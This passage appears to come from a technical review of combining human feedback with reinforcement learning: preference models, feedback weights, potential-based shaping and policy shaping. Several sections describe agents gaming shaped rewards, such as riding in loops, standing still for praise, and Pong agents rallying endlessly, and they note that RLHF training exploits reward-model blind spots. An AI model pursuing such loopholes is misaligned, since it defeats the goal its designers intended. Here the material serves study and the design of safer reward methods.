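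Zhang and colleagues could also have used those trajectories to measure how well the model predicts a trainer's ratings of play it hasn't seen. Instead, they support their claim that it generalises with a few example predictions on unseen trajectories. The agent's continued progress is only indirect evidence, because the environment reward is still available and the agent might have improved without the simulator.

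Regression also works poorly when trainers are inconsistent. If a trainer rates some exploratory behaviour at +0.8 early in the session and nearly identical behaviour at −0.4 later, the best the model can do is predict a rating in between, which the trainer never gave. GUIDE's model also has no equivalent of FRESH's heads for identifying predictions that should be discarded.

### Learning a score from comparisons

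An alternative is to use the ratings only to work out which of two pieces of behaviour the trainer preferred. This requires a way to turn preferences back into a score, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model gives each item a hidden strength, p, and assumes that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability

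P(i ≻ j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

An item with twice the strength of another wins two comparisons out of three. Writing each strength as p = eʳ, where r can be any number, gives

P(i ≻ j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

The probability now depends only on the difference between the two scores, much as it does in chess ratings. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

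Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the model to video clips one to two seconds long. Their network predicts a reward for each step, and a clip's score is the sum of those rewards. For clips A and B, training minimises

L = −y log P(A ≻ B) − (1 − y) log P(B ≻ A)

where y is 1 if the person prefers A, 0 if they prefer B and 0.5 if they call it a tie. The program discards pairs that the person cannot compare.

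People sometimes press the wrong button, even when the right answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. Suppose the model predicts a total reward 8 higher for the better clip, but the person picks the other one by accident. The loss from that mistake is about 3 with this assumption, instead of about 8 without it, so the mistake distorts the model less.

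Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the learned reward, because adding 5 to every clip's score leaves the differences between scores, and therefore the model's predictions, unchanged. Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled the learned reward to have an average of zero and a constant spread. They were replacing the environment reward and had removed early endings from their tasks. The zero point needs more care when a designer adds the learned reward to an environment reward. If the task ends as soon as the agent succeeds, a constant bonus on every step rewards the agent for taking longer.

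### Pref-GUIDE

In Pref-GUIDE, Ji and Chen used the Bradley–Terry model to replace GUIDE's simulator. Pref-GUIDE leaves the live session unchanged and converts the recorded ratings into preferences afterwards. It takes a window of ten consecutive ratings (five seconds), compares every pair of moments within it and labels the higher-rated one as preferred, or records a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range (0.1 on GUIDE's scale). The window then moves along by one rating.

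Ten minutes of feedback contain about 1,200 ratings, which yield roughly 10,800 distinct pairs. The pairs add no information to the ratings, and the conversion discards some. A difference of 0.2 and a difference of 2 produce the same label, and no pair directly compares moments that are minutes apart. The method helps only if the discarded details were mostly noise.

Ji and Chen tested their two main design choices, the window and the tie range, by removing each in turn, using the 15 trainers who scored best on a set of cognitive tests. Performance dropped noticeably both times. The window result suggests that trainers' standards drift. If the ratings were merely careless, pairs far apart in time should be about as reliable as close ones, and limiting comparisons to five seconds would help little. This is better evidence of drift than the maps of similar behaviour, but it is not conclusive,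 because moments close in time also tend to show similar situations, which may be easier to compare fairly.

Comparisons can also help when the judge is perfectly consistent. Christiano and colleagues had a program report either which clip had earned more reward or how much each had earned. On simulated robots, learning from the comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals varied so much in size. On Atari, where they had limited rewards to a narrow range, neither approach was consistently better. GUIDE's ratings already lie between −1 and 1, so large variations in size are unlikely to explain Pref-GUIDE's advantage.

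The conversion did not help every trainer. With models built separately for each person, Pref-GUIDE beat GUIDE in all three tasks for the top 15 trainers, but across all 50 it fell slightly behind in the treasure hunt. Ji and Chen therefore added a vote. For each pair of moments, each of the 50 models gives a preference or a tie, and the new label is the average. If 30 models rank A higher, ten rank B higher and ten give a tie, the label is (30 + 5)/50 = 0.7. They then train a final model on these averages. The published procedure uses the same tie range for the models' scores as for the original ratings, which looks doubtful because Bradley–Terry scores have a scale of their own. A model with widely spread scores would almost never register a tie.

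Voting gave the best results overall, and averaging worked better than a simple majority verdict, which treats 26 votes to 24 the same as 50 to 0. The most informative comparison is with a single model trained on everyone's data, because it uses the same feedback. That model did better than voting in Bowling but did not beat it in the other two tasks. The comparison with GUIDE is uneven because GUIDE's simulator learns from one person's ten minutes of feedback, while the voting model draws on 50 people's.

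Ji and Chen believe that voting works by diluting the noise from less consistent trainers, but their vote counts offer little support for this. The 15 trainers with the lowest cognitive scores made up 30% of the group, and their models cast between 29.0% and 30.0% of the winning votes, depending on the task, so they agreed with the consensus almost as often as the other models did. Voting may instead average out errors that all trainers make to a similar degree. If so, screening trainers with cognitive tests would help little once there are enough trainers.

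### Choosing the weights

The human signal in FRESH is much stronger than its small weights suggest, because their effect depends on the size of the environment reward, which Xiao and colleagues clip to between −1 and 1 at each step. With a weight of 0.2, five approved actions therefore add as much reward as a bowling roll, whether it knocks down one pin or all ten. At γ = 0.99, an agent that earned both bonuses on every step indefinitely would collect a discounted return of 30 from them.

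GUIDE adds the feedback to the environment reward without scaling it, which gives the feedback an implied weight of 1. In its two maze tasks, the environment reward is −1 per step and +10 for success, so a rating of +1 cancels the step penalty and a rating of −1 doubles it. An episode lasts up to 15 seconds, or about 30 ratings, so the trainer can add or subtract up to about 30 points, compared with the 10 points for success. If the designers had set the step penalty at 0.01 and the success reward at 0.1, the feedback would have far outweighed the environment reward.

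*Res-HIL* (2026) trains robots on manipulation tasks and penalises the steps that lead up to a human takeover. It subtracts λρⁱ from the reward at each of these steps, where i counts backwards from the takeover, ρ (at most 1) controls how quickly the penalty fades, and λ depends on the scale of the task reward. Penalties from frequent takeovers could still add up. With three penalised steps and ρ = 0.5, each takeover subtracts 1.75λ in total, so at λ = 0.1, six takeovers would outweigh a success worth 1. *Res-HIL* therefore also limits the total penalty in an episode. A similar limit would suit FRESH, since its bonuses can accumulate on every step.

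Few studies have tested the weight directly. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 with a simulated robot arm that had to move a can without hitting obstacles. The feedback came from brain recordings, which a network decoded into the probability that the person had noticed an error. The arm learned fastest and performed best at the end with a weight of 0.7, but this was the largest value they tried, so the best weight may be higher.

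That result doesn't justify large weights in general. Kim and colleagues replayed other researchers' recordings of 12 people watching a real robot make mistakes, so nobody was reacting to the simulated arm. They also scored the agents partly on how closely each one followed an expert's path, which the sparse environment reward did not measure. They caution that the best weight may depend on the task and how reliable the feedback is.

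It is also unclear whether the weight should change during training. Xiao and colleagues found that constant weights worked well. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a low weight, to leave room for exploration, and increasing it later. There is also a case for starting high and lowering the weight later because, as Bahrpeyma points out, feedback relative to the learner's current skill behaves more like an advantage than a fixed reward. In bowling, a trainer may praise a beginner for hitting any pins at all, and a model trained on this praise will keep rewarding the same mediocre roll after the agent can do better. FRESH has this problem too, because it retrains on all its labels, old and new.

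A constant weight is the simplest choice until someone compares these schedules directly. A designer can total the environment reward and the human signal separately over a typical episode, then choose a weight that keeps the weighted human total below the value of a success. The designer can then compare results at that weight with results at half the weight, double the weight and zero.

### Choosing the feedback budget

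Published budgets vary widely, and their units are not interchangeable.

| Method | Task | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| FRESH | Bowling | 500 labels, then more every 30 games |
| FRESH | Skiing | 5,000 labels, then more every 30 games |
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots | 700 comparisons |
| Christiano and colleagues | Atari games | 5,500 comparisons |
| GUIDE | Maze tasks | 10 minutes, or about 1,200 ratings |

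The comparisons took people three to five seconds each, so 5,500 of them would take roughly five to eight hours. With 700 comparisons, Christiano and colleagues' agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks, although the researchers trained only one agent per task on real human feedback. Tasks with richer images and longer chains of events seem to need more labels, but the type of task can be a poor guide, since FRESH's label counts differed tenfold between two Atari games.

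The timing of the labels matters as well as their number. Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they collected all the labels at the start, because the agent soon reached situations that the labels didn't cover. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues usually collected labels quickly at first and then more slowly, halving the rate each time the total amount of training doubled, so that each doubling got about the same number of labels. FRESH spaces its sessions evenly instead. Xiao's plots show about 175 games of training in Bowling and 1,400 in Skiing, enough for five further sessions in Bowling and 46 in Skiing. GUIDE stops collecting labels after ten minutes, so its simulator may also meet situations that the labels don't cover, although the environment reward offers some protection.

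Random selection is a reasonable default for choosing which cases people label, perhaps with some extra labels for rare successes. Christiano and colleagues tried to label the cases where the model was least certain, by choosing pairs of clips on which several copies of their network disagreed. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random.

The designer should set aside some of the labels to test the feedback model, and not use them to train it or to decide when to stop training. Overall accuracy is misleading because, with FRESH's ratio of five bad labels to one good, a model that always answered "bad" would be right about 83% of the time. The designer therefore needs to check accuracy on the good labels separately, but a fifth of Bowling's initial 500 labels would include only about 17 good ones.

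## Keeping the added reward from changing the goal

Extra reward can make an agent worse at its task even if the trainer never gives a wrong answer. Suppose an agent starts at one end of a corridor. Reaching the far end, ten steps away, earns 1 and finishes the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, that reward is worth 0.99⁹, or 0.91, at the start. The trainer approves of the starting square, perhaps because the agent keeps wandering off into side rooms, and the program pays a bonus of 0.1 for every step that ends there. Standing on the square forever is then worth

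0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

so an agent that maximises its return stands still. The bonus would have to be below about 0.009, less than a hundredth of the reward for reaching the goal, before walking became the better choice. A longer corridor would need a smaller bonus still.

In the best-known real case, from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm were training an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for making progress toward it. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward again and again.

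Xiao and colleagues expected similar trouble with FRESH early in training, when the feedback network has seen too few labels. They added a penalty for when the screen barely changes, and they report that it worked well. But the penalty only affects an agent that stands still. An agent that moves back and forth between two approved positions changes the screen every time and avoids the penalty. Because FRESH doesn't subtract reward for disapproved steps, an agent gains reward from any loop that includes even one approved step.

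### Do people give feedback that creates loops?

People often give feedback that rewards going in circles. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. Each person watched 24 dogs make one move each and responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers then added up each person's responses to the six moves of a loop that returned to its starting point. The total was positive for 36 of the 39, with an average of +1.20. A dog trained to maximise this feedback could therefore keep collecting reward by repeating the loop, without ever entering the house.

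Seventeen people rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 17 rewarded any move that kept the dog on the path, even a move away from the door, so a dog could have earned treats by pacing back and forth. Only one person gave feedback that suited a learner trying to maximise its rewards.

Those people never saw a dog take advantage of them. In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight game days. It improved, behaved perfectly on days six and seven, and then walked the loop on day eight. By then people were giving less praise for correct steps, as if weaning the dog off treats, but 24 of the 37 still gave the loop a positive total, and the average was +0.67. The dog was following a script and walked the loop only once, so we can't tell whether people would have stopped rewarding it after ten laps.

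Ho, Cushman and colleagues found in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019) that people used rewards to communicate even when training algorithms that responded to feedback. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) describes people failing to teach simple reinforcement learners to follow a trail across a 3×3 grid, because the learners often found loops that yielded net positive reward.

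A learner can gain from repeating a loop of rewarded actions only if it takes future feedback into account. In the model that Ho and colleagues used in 2015, a learner that ignores future feedback behaves like one that treats each reward as "correct" or "incorrect". In a 2012 paper on discounting in episodic tasks, Knox and Stone found that trainers tend to give more positive than negative reward, and that agents learning from human reward alone needed to discount future reward heavily.

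That remedy doesn't carry over to reward shaping if one discount factor applies to the whole sum. Lowering the factor to 0.5 in the corridor reduces the value of standing still from 10 to 0.2, but it also reduces the value of the goal from 0.91 to 0.002.

### Paying for progress and charging for retreat

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that cannot create profitable loops. The designer gives every state s a score, Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives

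F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the environment reward. Moving to a state with a much higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back costs at least as much.

The proof is short. Follow the agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the extra reward with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on down the line. After T steps, all that remains is

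γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. Every policy that starts in s₀ therefore receives the same total extra reward, −Φ(s₀), whatever it does. The same argument applies from any state onwards, so the best achievable Q-values in the shaped task are

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtraction is the same for every action in a state, which leaves the ranking of the actions, and so the best policies, unchanged.

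If the starting square of the corridor has a potential of 0.1 and every other square has a potential of 0, standing still gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.001 per step, for a discounted total of −0.1. Walking to the goal gives an added reward of −0.1 on the first step, so its total value is 0.91 − 0.1 = 0.81. Walking is still better than standing still by 0.91, the same as without a trainer.

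That potential does no lasting harm, but it doesn't help either, because it penalises the agent for leaving the start. A better one rises by 0.1 per square, from 0 at the start to 0.9 on the last square before the goal, and is 0 at the goal.

| Move | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| From the start to the next square | 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = +0.099 |
| From potential 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.095 |
| Back again, from 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.104 |
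| Standing still at 0.5 | 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005 |
| Last step, onto the goal | 0.99 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 |

The agent now receives added reward from the first step, and moving back and forth reduces its total reward. Reaching the goal takes away all the added reward it has received, but the goal's own reward of 1 still leaves a net reward of 0.1 for that step.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other kind of additive reward is sure to preserve the best policies if the designer knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions. Bahrpeyma points out that people sometimes read too much into this. Other kinds can be safe under further conditions, and one recent construction for episodic tasks allows arbitrary bonuses as long as it subtracts each one again before the episode ends.

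### Where the guarantee can fail

When an episode ends after T steps, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) has not shrunk to zero, and the agent can change it by choosing where to finish. Suppose the corridor has a side exit three steps from the start that ends the episode and earns nothing. If a feedback network gives the exit's final screen a potential of 1 and the goal's a potential of 0, leaving by the exit is worth 0.99³, or 0.97, compared with 0.91 for the goal. The standard remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero. As Bahrpeyma notes, a learned potential won't meet this condition automatically, so the programmer has to impose it.

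Common implementation choices can also stop the added rewards from cancelling out. F has to use the same discount factor as the learner. Clipping the total reward to a fixed range after adding F can reduce one value of F but leave the later value that should offset it unchanged. A confidence rule like the one in FRESH would have to act on the potentials, for example by setting Φ(s) to zero where the heads disagree. If it removed individual values of F instead, the agent might receive a bonus for entering a state without the matching penalty for leaving it.

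Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem only covers which policies are best and doesn't guarantee faster learning. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for Q-learning with a table of values, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the table at Φ(s) instead of zero. The trainer's scores are in effect initial estimates, which experience then overwrites. The equivalence isn't exact for deep networks, where predictions from theory can be wrong. Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential function measurably improved deep reinforcement learning, though in theory it should make no difference.

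If shaping amounts to a first guess at state values, the best potential is the value of each state under the optimal policy. The shaped Q-value of an action then equals its advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for the rest. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that finding these values requires solving the task, and uses the agent's current estimates instead. A trainer who scores states also provides estimates of the optimal values, and can do so before the agent has learned anything.

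### Turning a trainer's advice into potentials

State labels are the easiest feedback to convert into a potential. FRESH's network already predicts the probability that a state is good, and a weighted version of that probability could serve as Φ(s). Xiao and colleagues suggest converting their network's output into potentials as future work. But this potential would use only the state labels, which were the less useful half of the feedback in Bowling.

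Action labels need a potential that depends on the action as well as the state. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed one in 2003:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the agent's next action. The sum still cancels, but now Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), and the amount subtracted differs between actions. To recover the best policy, the agent has to add the potential back and choose the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

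Feedback models also change during training. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that potentials may change over time if each state's potential is the one in force when the agent is there:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The reward added on entering a state then still cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it. An agent that trains repeatedly on stored experience, as a DQN does, can easily violate this. If FRESH kept the old Φ(s) for a stored step but computed Φ(s′) with a newly retrained feedback network, the terms would no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma explains that recomputing both with the latest network restores the potential-based form, although the agent then learns a series of slightly different tasks, and the theorem doesn't cover how well that works.

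These methods still require the trainer to express advice as potentials, and advice doesn't always come in that form. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and sets Φ to 1 for both. If the action leads from one state to the other, the extra reward without discounting is 1 − 1 = 0, so the advice doesn't encourage the action.

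### Learned potentials, and a flaw in the proof

Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to let trainers specify rewards directly and have the program find potentials that produce them. Call the trainer's reward H(s, a). The program needs a Φ for which γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals H(s, a), or equivalently

Φ(s, a) = −H(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

This is the equation for a Q-value in a task whose reward is −H, the trainer's reward with its sign reversed. The agent can therefore learn Φ with the same algorithm it uses for the task, by training a second set of Q-values on −H. Once Φ has converged, the added reward equals H on average.

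They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the corner opposite the start, rewarding every move right or down. An agent that simply added this reward got worse over its 100 episodes, as it learned to collect reward by moving back and forth. The agent with learned potentials found the goal much faster than one without advice. On a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, the method also did better than the other ways they tried to use the same advice.

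If the extra reward ends up equal to the trainer's reward, the agent receives the same reward as it did in the corridor, so it isn't obvious why it doesn't stand still. For example, if the trainer gives 0.1 per step for standing still, Φ settles at −10 and the extra reward is 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 per step.

The 2015 paper's answer was that the potentials start at zero. According to its proof, the shaped Q-values differ from the true ones only by the initial potential, Φ₀, so with Φ₀ = 0 the agent has nothing to add back. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this is true only of the first step the agent ever takes. After that, the difference is the current potential, Φₜ. In the corridor, standing still has a true value of 0 and a potential of −10, so its shaped value is 0 − (−10) = 10. Walking has a true value of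 0.91 and a potential of about zero, so its shaped value is about 0.91. An agent that adds nothing back therefore stands still, while one that adds back the current potential compares 0 with 0.91 and walks.

Nobody noticed the flaw because the original experiments had used only helpful advice. Behboudian and colleagues built a 2 × 2 grid in which the advice rewarded moves away from the goal. Across 50 runs, the 2015 method did not settle on the shortest route, even with much more exploration, but the corrected version did. Harutyunyan co-authored the correction.

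After the correction, an agent given good advice learned more slowly than one given none. Rewarding an action makes its potential more and more negative, so the value the agent now adds back is lower than the one used to shape its earlier rewards, and the difference penalises the behaviour the trainer wants. Scores that designers assign to states avoid this problem because nothing has to be added back. But a program that turns raw approval into potentials can lose either the guarantee that the goal stays the same or the faster learning that advice is meant to provide.

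### Advice that fades

Behboudian and colleagues proposed leaving the reward alone. In policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES, the agent learns ordinary Q-values from the environment reward and a separate value function from the advice. It picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξ·A_H(s, a)

where A_H is the discounted sum of the trainer's rewards (the negative of Φ above). The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls in equal steps to 0 over a fixed number of episodes. From then on the agent is an ordinary learner, and the guarantee is simply that ordinary learning will reach the best policy if it continues for long enough.

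PIES found the shortest route in the 2 × 2 grid despite the bad advice, and it learned faster than an agent without advice on the large grid and the pole-balancing task. However, the researchers chose how quickly to fade the advice based on its quality. In the 2 × 2 grid, the best setting faded bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. In practice, someone training an agent wouldn't know in advance whether the advice was good. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes this objection, noting that a fixed schedule spends too long on bad advice and may drop good advice too soon.

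These are also small tasks with programmed advice. Real trainers are less consistent, though PIES at least limits how long their mistakes can matter.

### When the trainer is right and the reward is wrong

Every guarantee so far protects the environment reward, including any mistakes in it. Suppose the straight route down the corridor crosses a flowerbed, which the designer forgot to include in the reward. A detour takes four extra steps, so the goal is worth 0.88 by the detour and 0.91 by the direct route. A plain penalty of 0.1 for stepping on the flowers would make the detour better.

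If the program turns the same objection into a potential of −0.1 for the flowerbed, the agent receives a penalty of 0.099 for entering it. Leaving on the next step earns a reward of 0.1, which is worth 0.099 after discounting. The penalty and reward cancel, so the agent tramples the flowers. They would also cancel with a potential of −100. The large penalty on entry might keep the agent away for a while during training, but the theorem implies that this would delay learning the best policy without changing it. PIES has the same limitation, since the trainer's objections stop counting when ξ reaches zero.

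The choice depends on whether the designer trusts the written reward or the trainer more. If a household robot's reward was written hastily, a method that guarantees the trainer can never change which behaviour is optimal will also keep the trainer from correcting any mistakes in that reward.

The trainer could have two separate controls, one for "getting closer", which the program converts into potentials, and one for "don't do that", which it subtracts as a plain penalty. Penalties can't create a loop that the agent gains reward by repeating, though heavy ones may teach it to do nothing or to end the episode early. The trainer would also need to know what each control does, and the dog-training experiments suggest that people don't naturally think about feedback in those terms.

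### "Approximately" potential-based shaping in language models

Researchers have recently brought potential-based shaping to the training of language models. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a July 2026 paper, presents a method called MeRLa. Ordinary RLHF scores a response y to a prompt x with a learned reward model. MeRLa adds a second score:

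R̂(x, y) = R_base(x, y) + 0.3·S(x, y)

A small network computes S from the prompt and the response. Before the main training, this network is trained on 64 auxiliary tasks to help the total score rank preferred responses above rejected ones. Its loss also includes a conservation loss, which penalises the squared distance between S and the nearest potential-based function. Chu describes the resulting S as approximately potential-based and argues that it therefore preserves the best policy.

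A guarantee that holds only approximately is generally weak. If the extra reward is off by up to ε on each step, the error in the return can reach ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at a discount factor of 0.99. In the corridor, an error of 0.01 per step in favour of standing still could add up to 1, which is more than the goal is worth. MeRLa adds S only once per response, so its errors don't build up this way. Chu reports a final conservation loss of 0.0034 and, from a residual of 0.003, calculates that shaping can change the ranking of responses by at most 0.001. But the loss is an average of squared errors, so a typical error is its square root, about 0.06, or nearly 0.02 after multiplying by 0.3. That is still small compared with the base rewards' standard deviation of 0.80.

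The bigger problem would remain if the conservation loss were zero. Chu's potential-based form gives a potential φ to each partial response and adds up the changes, token by token. With no discounting, the sum is

S(x, y) = φ(x, y) − φ(x)

The second term depends only on the prompt, but the first depends on the finished response, which the model chooses. Chu argues in a proof sketch that because the sum depends only on the initial and final states, the policy doesn't affect it. That conclusion would be true only if every response ended with the same potential.

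For example, two responses might have base rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and final potentials of 0 and 0.5. Their shaped scores are 1.0 and 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.05, so the second response is now the best, even though S fits the potential form exactly. Any scoring of complete responses fits this form, because φ(x, y) can be any number. Discounting changes the arithmetic, but the sum still depends on the response.

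Setting the final potentials to zero would restore the guarantee but also remove the benefit. Without discounting, S would then be the same for every response to a given prompt. GRPO, the algorithm in Chu's main experiments, compares several responses to the same prompt, so adding the same constant to all their rewards would have no effect.

On Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, MeRLa raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, from 84.3% with GRPO alone to 90.8%, and accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 44.5% to 53.4%. Leaving out the conservation loss lowered performance by about 3%, which suggests that the term helps keep the second score under control. The gains most likely come from S correcting some of the base model's rankings of responses. Chu proposed the method because reward models have blind spots that training exploits, and a method that truly preserved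 the responses the base model scores highest would have preserved those blind spots too.

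## Using feedback to choose actions or scale updates instead

The idea behind PIES is to use advice only to choose actions. A simpler version appeared ten years earlier and did well in early comparisons with adding feedback to the reward. Other methods treat a trainer's "good" as evidence that an action is correct, or as a sign that the agent has improved.

### Eight ways to combine a feedback model with reward

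In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) combined SARSA(λ) with a finished TAMER model, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the trainer's feedback. SARSA(λ) is a relative of Q-learning that estimates the value of the policy the agent is following. In the table, β is the weight on the TAMER model.

| Technique | What it does | Total reward compared with SARSA(λ) alone |
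|---|---|---|
| Reward addition | trains on R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) | higher |
| Extra feature | gives Ĥ(s, a) to the learner as an input | lower |
| Starting values | trains Q to match βĤ before learning begins | no consistent gain |
| Q augmentation | uses Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) for choosing and for learning | higher |
| Extra action | adds "do what TAMER would do" to the options | depends on the trainer |
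| Action biasing | picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) | highest |
| Control sharing | with probability min(β, 1), picks the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a) | second highest |
| Potential | adds the change in a state's best predicted feedback | little different |

The task was mountain car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one, and the agent loses a point per step. Knox and Stone used models from two of 19 trainers, a typical one and the best one, and ran each technique at least 30 times for 500 episodes. They suggest that the potential did little because trainers' feedback mostly ranks the actions within a state and carries little information about which states are better.

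The 2010 results don't isolate the effect of where feedback enters, because reward addition, action biasing and control sharing all used a weight that shrank by 2% after each episode, while the four worst techniques had no fading weight. But fading can't explain why reward addition did worse than action biasing, since both weights shrank at the same rate.

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, repeated the four best techniques on mountain car and added cart pole. Action biasing and control sharing beat both SARSA(λ) alone and TAMER alone on both tasks, in total reward and in final performance. These two techniques were also the easiest to tune across a range of weights, followed by Q augmentation and then reward addition. Reward addition made no significant difference on cart pole, even at its best weight. Knox and Stone concluded that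 feedback should guide the agent's choice of actions rather than change its value estimates. One of the two researchers trained the cart pole model, and both tasks are small, so the ranking may not hold for deep networks.

Action biasing still needs a weight that suits the task. In a later test, Knox and Stone used 100 for mountain car and 200 for cart pole, near the top of the useful range. These weights are much larger than the 0.2 in FRESH because the term they multiply is weighed against Q-values, which are around −100 in mountain car, rather than the reward for a single step. The weight in control sharing is a probability, so it depends less on the scale of the reward.

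In that test, the trainer could step in while the agent was learning. The program raised β in situations similar to those the trainer had recently rated and let it fall elsewhere. Even the weakest combination earned almost twice the reward of SARSA(λ) alone, though each condition had only three runs and the trainer was an author.

### What action biasing does to a loop

Action biasing doesn't stop an agent from choosing a praised loop. In the corridor, walking is worth 0.91 and standing still for one step before walking is worth 0.90. The difference is about 0.009, so a bias of 0.1 towards standing still is enough to make the agent stand still, just as a reward of 0.1 is.

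When the trainer's influence fades, an agent trained with reward addition has to unlearn that standing still is worth up to 10, but with action biasing the Q-values contain only environment reward. If those Q-values are accurate and the weight shrinks by 2% per episode, the agent starts walking after about 120 episodes. Some random exploration is still necessary so that the agent tries walking often enough to learn its value.

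The starting Q-values also matter. Designers often set them too high on purpose so that the agent tries every action. Knox and Stone found that this worked best for SARSA(λ) alone but badly with feedback. Trying an action lowers its inflated estimate, so the trainer's preferred actions soon look worse than bad ones the agent hasn't tried. Nearly all the combinations did better when the Q-values started low.

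### Policy shaping: approval as evidence

Policy shaping removes the need to choose a weight by asking how often the trainer is right. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed treating each "right" or "wrong" label as a noisy report on whether the action is optimal. Let C be the probability that a label is correct and Δ the number of approvals minus disapprovals for one action in one state. If the action was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, the probability that it is right is

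P = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 3, this is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) = 0.985. Each approval multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so three approvals make them 64 to 1. At C = 0.5, labels are no better than coin tosses and the probability stays at 0.5.

Only the difference between the counts matters, so 13 approvals and 10 disapprovals also give 0.985. That figure is doubtful, because a trainer who contradicts herself that often is probably not right 80% of the time.

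Griffith and colleagues also assume that the trainer has a single best action in mind for each state. The score for action a is then

C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for the other actions)

If one of four actions has three net approvals and the others have no labels, the feedback gives that action a probability of 64/67, or 0.955. The agent multiplies each action's probability from feedback by its probability from the agent's own experience, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if there are only two actions and experience gives the approved one a 30% chance of being best, three approvals raise that chance to 96%.

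A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that counting labels still turns them into values. The objection is largely right. If the agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^(Q/τ), a common exploration rule in which τ controls randomness, multiplying by the single-best-action score is the same as replacing each Q(s, a) with

Q(s, a) + τ·Δ·ln(C / (1 − C))

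This is action biasing with a weight set by the trainer's accuracy, C. A label from someone who is right 80% of the time counts about seven times as much as one from someone who is right 55% of the time. This improves on choosing the weight by trial and error, provided the designer can estimate C.

Griffith and colleagues tested the method on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, and a program gave the labels. The table shows the Pac-Man results on a scale where 0 is learning without feedback and 1 is the highest possible reward. The paper's own table swaps the settings of two conditions, so the middle column here follows the paper's text.

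| Method | All actions labelled, all correctly | All labelled, 55% correctly | Half labelled, 80% correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy shaping | 0.77 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | −0.33 | 0.25 |
| Reward addition | 0.54 | −0.47 | 0.17 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | −2.87 | −0.18 |

When the labels were nearly random, policy shaping did little harm, but control sharing did severe harm because it lets the feedback alone decide an action. However, policy shaping used the true value of C in every condition, while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect labels. The researchers acknowledge that other settings might have helped. They also subtracted a few points for all but one of the equally good actions in a state, to match policy shaping's assumption that each state has only one best action.

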